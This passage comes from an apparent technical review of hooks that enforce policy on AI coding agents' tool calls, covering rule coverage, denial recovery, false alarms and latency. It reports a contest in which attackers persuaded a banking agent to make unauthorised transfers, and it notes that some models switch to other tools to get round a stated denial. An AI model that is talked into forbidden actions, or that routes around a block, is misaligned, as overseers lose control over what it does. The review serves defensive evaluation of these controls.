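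YUL can miss outdated dependencies, although Sharma and colleagues say it guarantees that agents never use them. In two Opus runs, the outdated version was in a part of the configuration file that YUL doesn't parse. It also can't reliably check files such as Python's `setup.py`, which can build the list of packages with ordinary code.

The rule itself is also a problem, because the latest release may not work with the rest of the project. Both agents sometimes chose an older one for that reason. The study measured which version the agent declared, not whether the finished project worked. The latest release can also be malicious. Bagmar and Saraf cite a 2026 attack in which people downloaded malicious versions of the LiteLLM package more than 119,000 times in under three hours. During that time, a hook requiring the latest release could have steered agents towards a malicious version. Requiring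 a version that is at least a few days old and has no known vulnerabilities would avoid much of this risk.

### Commercial products

Several companies sell products that use Cursor's hooks. Cursor's documentation listed the same eight partners in May and September 2026:

| Purpose | Companies |
|---|---|
| Monitoring and restricting MCP tools | MintMCP, Oasis Security, Runlayer |
| Checking generated code for security problems | Corridor, Semgrep |
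| Scanning package installations for malware | Endor Labs |
| Reviewing agent actions for attacks and dangerous calls | Snyk |
| Checking that secrets are available without writing them to disk | 1Password |

The list is evidence that companies consider the protocol good enough to build on and expect some customers to deploy hooks across an organisation. It includes no detection or false-alarm rates and no customer numbers, so it doesn't show that any of the products work well.

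### A fixed policy against persuasive attackers

One argument for hooks is that a script can still block a tool call after an attacker has persuaded the model to make it. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, tested this with a public contest in which participants tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers, with a $5,000 prize for beating the hardest level. A policy program checked each transfer against a signed list of the agent's permissions and limits. The contest produced 4,437 decisions in 1,151 sessions.

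At the easiest level, where the policy allowed almost everything, participants succeeded in 74.6% of 788 attempts. The model refused to request a transfer in about a quarter of the attempts, and the policy stopped only five. At the hardest level, all 879 attempts failed.

That zero is weaker evidence than it looks. In one place, Uchibeke describes the hardest policy as granting no capabilities and a limit of $0, which would stop every transfer, including legitimate ones. Elsewhere, Uchibeke says the policy allowed transfers to approved recipients within set limits. Under either description, the contest had no ordinary customers, so it can't show how often a useful policy would block legitimate transfers. Participants also chose their own levels, and Uchibeke founded the company that makes the system. The contest does show that a model's judgement is a poor last defence, since most attackers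 got past it.

Zhou (2026), in *CATP*, ran a smaller test on real coding agents, connecting a policy hook to Claude Code 2.1.159 and Codex 0.155.1 and replacing the model with a program that requested fixed tool calls. In each product, Zhou tried an allowed and a forbidden version of both a shell command and a file write, then checked the disk. The four forbidden actions left no file behind, and the four allowed ones ran. Both products obeyed the hook in these basic cases, but eight cases can't cover every way an agent could reach a file.

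### How many written rules have a control behind them

Many developers write their security rules in CLAUDE.md without setting up anything to enforce them. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files to find how many of their security rules Claude Code could enforce with built-in controls, such as permission rules or the sandbox. A language model identified 870 security rules and matched 144 of them (16.6%) to a control. Two security practitioners then checked a sample, and the estimate fell to 4.4% when they required the control to cover the whole rule.

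The model's 144 matches show which controls would do the work:

| Control | Rules |
|---|---|
| Deny rule | 99 |
| Ask rule | 33 |
| Allow rule | 4 |
| Network sandbox | 3 |
| Permission mode | 3 |
| Filesystem sandbox | 2 |

A deny rule can enforce "do not run rails credentials" because that instruction names one command. No deny rule is equivalent to "never commit secrets or tokens", because permission rules check commands and paths, not whether a commit contains secrets.

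Yan didn't count hooks, since they need code or another model's judgement, so the study doesn't show that 95% of the rules are unenforceable. For example, a hook can search a commit for secrets, and a team may already run such a check somewhere else. Yan's search found only about two thirds of the security rules in the files, and most of the repositories were new and little known. The model matched 16.6% of the rules in the first collection of files and 25.1% in a second.

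A missing control matters more the less often agents follow written rules without one. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked commits to evaluate whether agents followed 2,053 instructions of all kinds. Agents always followed 54.4% of them and never followed 37.3%. A team therefore can't assume that an agent that follows some of its rules will follow the others.

In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026), Claude Code with Opus 5 complied with 78.0% of direct instructions but only 64.2% of conditional ones. Adding a reason to a direct instruction did not significantly change compliance. Conditional rules are often good candidates for a hook, if the hook's script can check the condition.

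### What the model does after a denial

After a denial, the model may correct the call, try another way or give up. The harness can also end the run. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists a hook's refusal as one of 13 ways a tool call can end, and says the model should receive the text of the refusal. If a permission request closes unanswered, the model should instead be told that nobody refused the call, so it may ask again.

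YUL's high correction rates are close to a best case because its message usually contains the exact replacement. Agents in ActPlane's tests also usually complied once they knew the reason.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) reports much lower rates. It compared plain denials with denials that explained what was missing, using five models. The explanations helped, but not by much:

| | Plain denial | Denial with explanation |
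|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Denied actions that the agent later completed properly | 5.5% | 9.1% |
| Task success | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The rise in task success could easily be chance (p = 0.13). The clearer benefit is that agents repeated fewer forbidden calls. These results probably differ from YUL's because the denials were of different kinds. An agent can easily replace a version number, but it can't always get a missing confirmation, and some actions shouldn't happen at all, so a low recovery rate in those cases doesn't mean the denial message was poor.

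Even a clear suggestion can fail if the model treats it as suspect. DeepSeek treated the message as a possible prompt injection in 11 of the YUL runs, and in two it never accepted the correction. In one run it reasoned that version 7 of a GitHub action "doesn't exist", because the release was newer than its training data. Opus accepted the same kind of suggestion without voicing suspicion. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to the harness. Claude Code labels the message as coming from a hook, and its built-in instructions are to treat hook feedback as coming from the user. OpenCode presented YUL's message as an ordinary tool error, without identifying its source.

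A denial message should also make clear that the hook blocked the call on purpose. In *From Denial to Detour* (2026), all nine models switched to another tool less often after a stated denial than after a technical fault. Claude Code labels a denial by exit code 2 a "hook error", so the hook should give a reason that shows nothing is broken, such as "Company policy forbids this". The hook still has to cover other tools that could do the same thing, because some models try them even after a stated denial.

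### False alarms

A guard that often blocks harmless calls wastes time, and users may switch it off. *TACT-Bench* (2026) compared three guards for a tool-using assistant based on Claude Opus 4.8. One applied fixed rules, and the other two asked a model to judge each call that would change something.

| Guard | Calls checked | Calls blocked | Harmless calls wrongly blocked | Recovery after a block |
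|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 232 | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Model with a checklist | 264 | 51 | 8.2% | 41.3% |
| Model with the plain policy | 244 | 21 | 4.3% | 38.9% |

The fixed rules had no false alarms, but someone had to derive them from the policy by hand. They also blocked only three calls, so the 100% recovery rate is weak evidence. Fixed rules can also be inaccurate, as Google's secret scanner shows.

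A model can screen an agent's actions much more accurately when its instructions are clearer. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested decision models, which return probabilities for a set of questions without writing text. With a one-sentence definition for each rule, the model Jev 1.14 interrupted 77 of 252 harmless actions (30.6%). After Beno added examples of what each rule does and doesn't cover, the model interrupted 12 (4.8%), and the share of hazards it detected rose from 89.3% to 98.2%.

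The same approach should help with prompt hooks in Claude Code and Cursor. A rule against deleting data could say that dry runs and moves to the trash don't count. The hook should also send the judge the whole command. When Beno truncated 20 very long actions, ten models' hazard detection rate on them fell from 100% to 65.2%. Results on real tool calls may be worse, because language models wrote the test cases and Beno works for a company that sells this kind of check.

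It is harder to tell how much a guard lowers task success. LEANGUARD compares two setups that both have a guard, so it shows the value of an explanation but not the effect of adding the guard. YUL gives no figures for whether the agents completed their tasks.

### The delay for each call

Even a fast check adds a delay to every call it covers, and running a model as the judge can add far more. *StateMirror* (2026) measured both kinds of check for tool calls that refer to things that don't exist, such as missing files. These are the median delays from the studies that measured them:

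| Check | Median delay |
|---|---|
| *StateMirror*, without a model | 1.5 ms |
| Uchibeke's policy check on a server | 53 ms, plus the network trip |
| Beno's test of Jev 1.14 | 120 ms |
| Zhou's hook with no policy to apply | 145 ms |
| Uchibeke's policy check on the user's machine | 174 ms |
| Zhou's hook with a policy | 230 ms |
| Language models as judges in *StateMirror* | 14.5 to 17.7 s |

The figures come from different machines and checks, so small differences between rows mean little. Zhou's are the most useful for Claude Code because they include the time taken to start a new process for each call. On an older Intel Mac, starting the program took most of the time. Checking the policy and saving an audit record added about 85 ms.

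Zhou's hook would add 46 seconds to a job with 200 tool calls. A model judge that takes 15 seconds per call would add 50 minutes. Prompt hooks use small, fast models by default, so they may take much less time, but it still makes sense to run them only on the few calls that need judgement.

*TraceLab* (2026) found a median overhead of 0.13 seconds around Codex tool calls, including time for approvals and starting the shell. A hook like Zhou's would more than double that, but it would still be short compared with the model's own turn, which Zheng and colleagues put at 2 to 10 seconds.

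Google advises hook authors to run slow operations in parallel and to cache results. For example, a package hook could keep registry responses for an hour so that it doesn't look up the same package before every installation.

Cursor reduced the delay on its side in a January 8, 2026 release of its terminal program. Its forum announcement (Cursor, 2026) said that hooks now run in parallel and that users with several scripts should expect them to run 10 to 20 times faster. The changelog entry, *New CLI Features and Improved CLI Performance* (2026), confirms "major hooks performance improvements" but gives no figure. Running hooks in parallel doesn't help a user with only one, and it can make three equally slow scripts at most three times faster, so the 10 to 20 times figure must assume many scripts or include other improvements.
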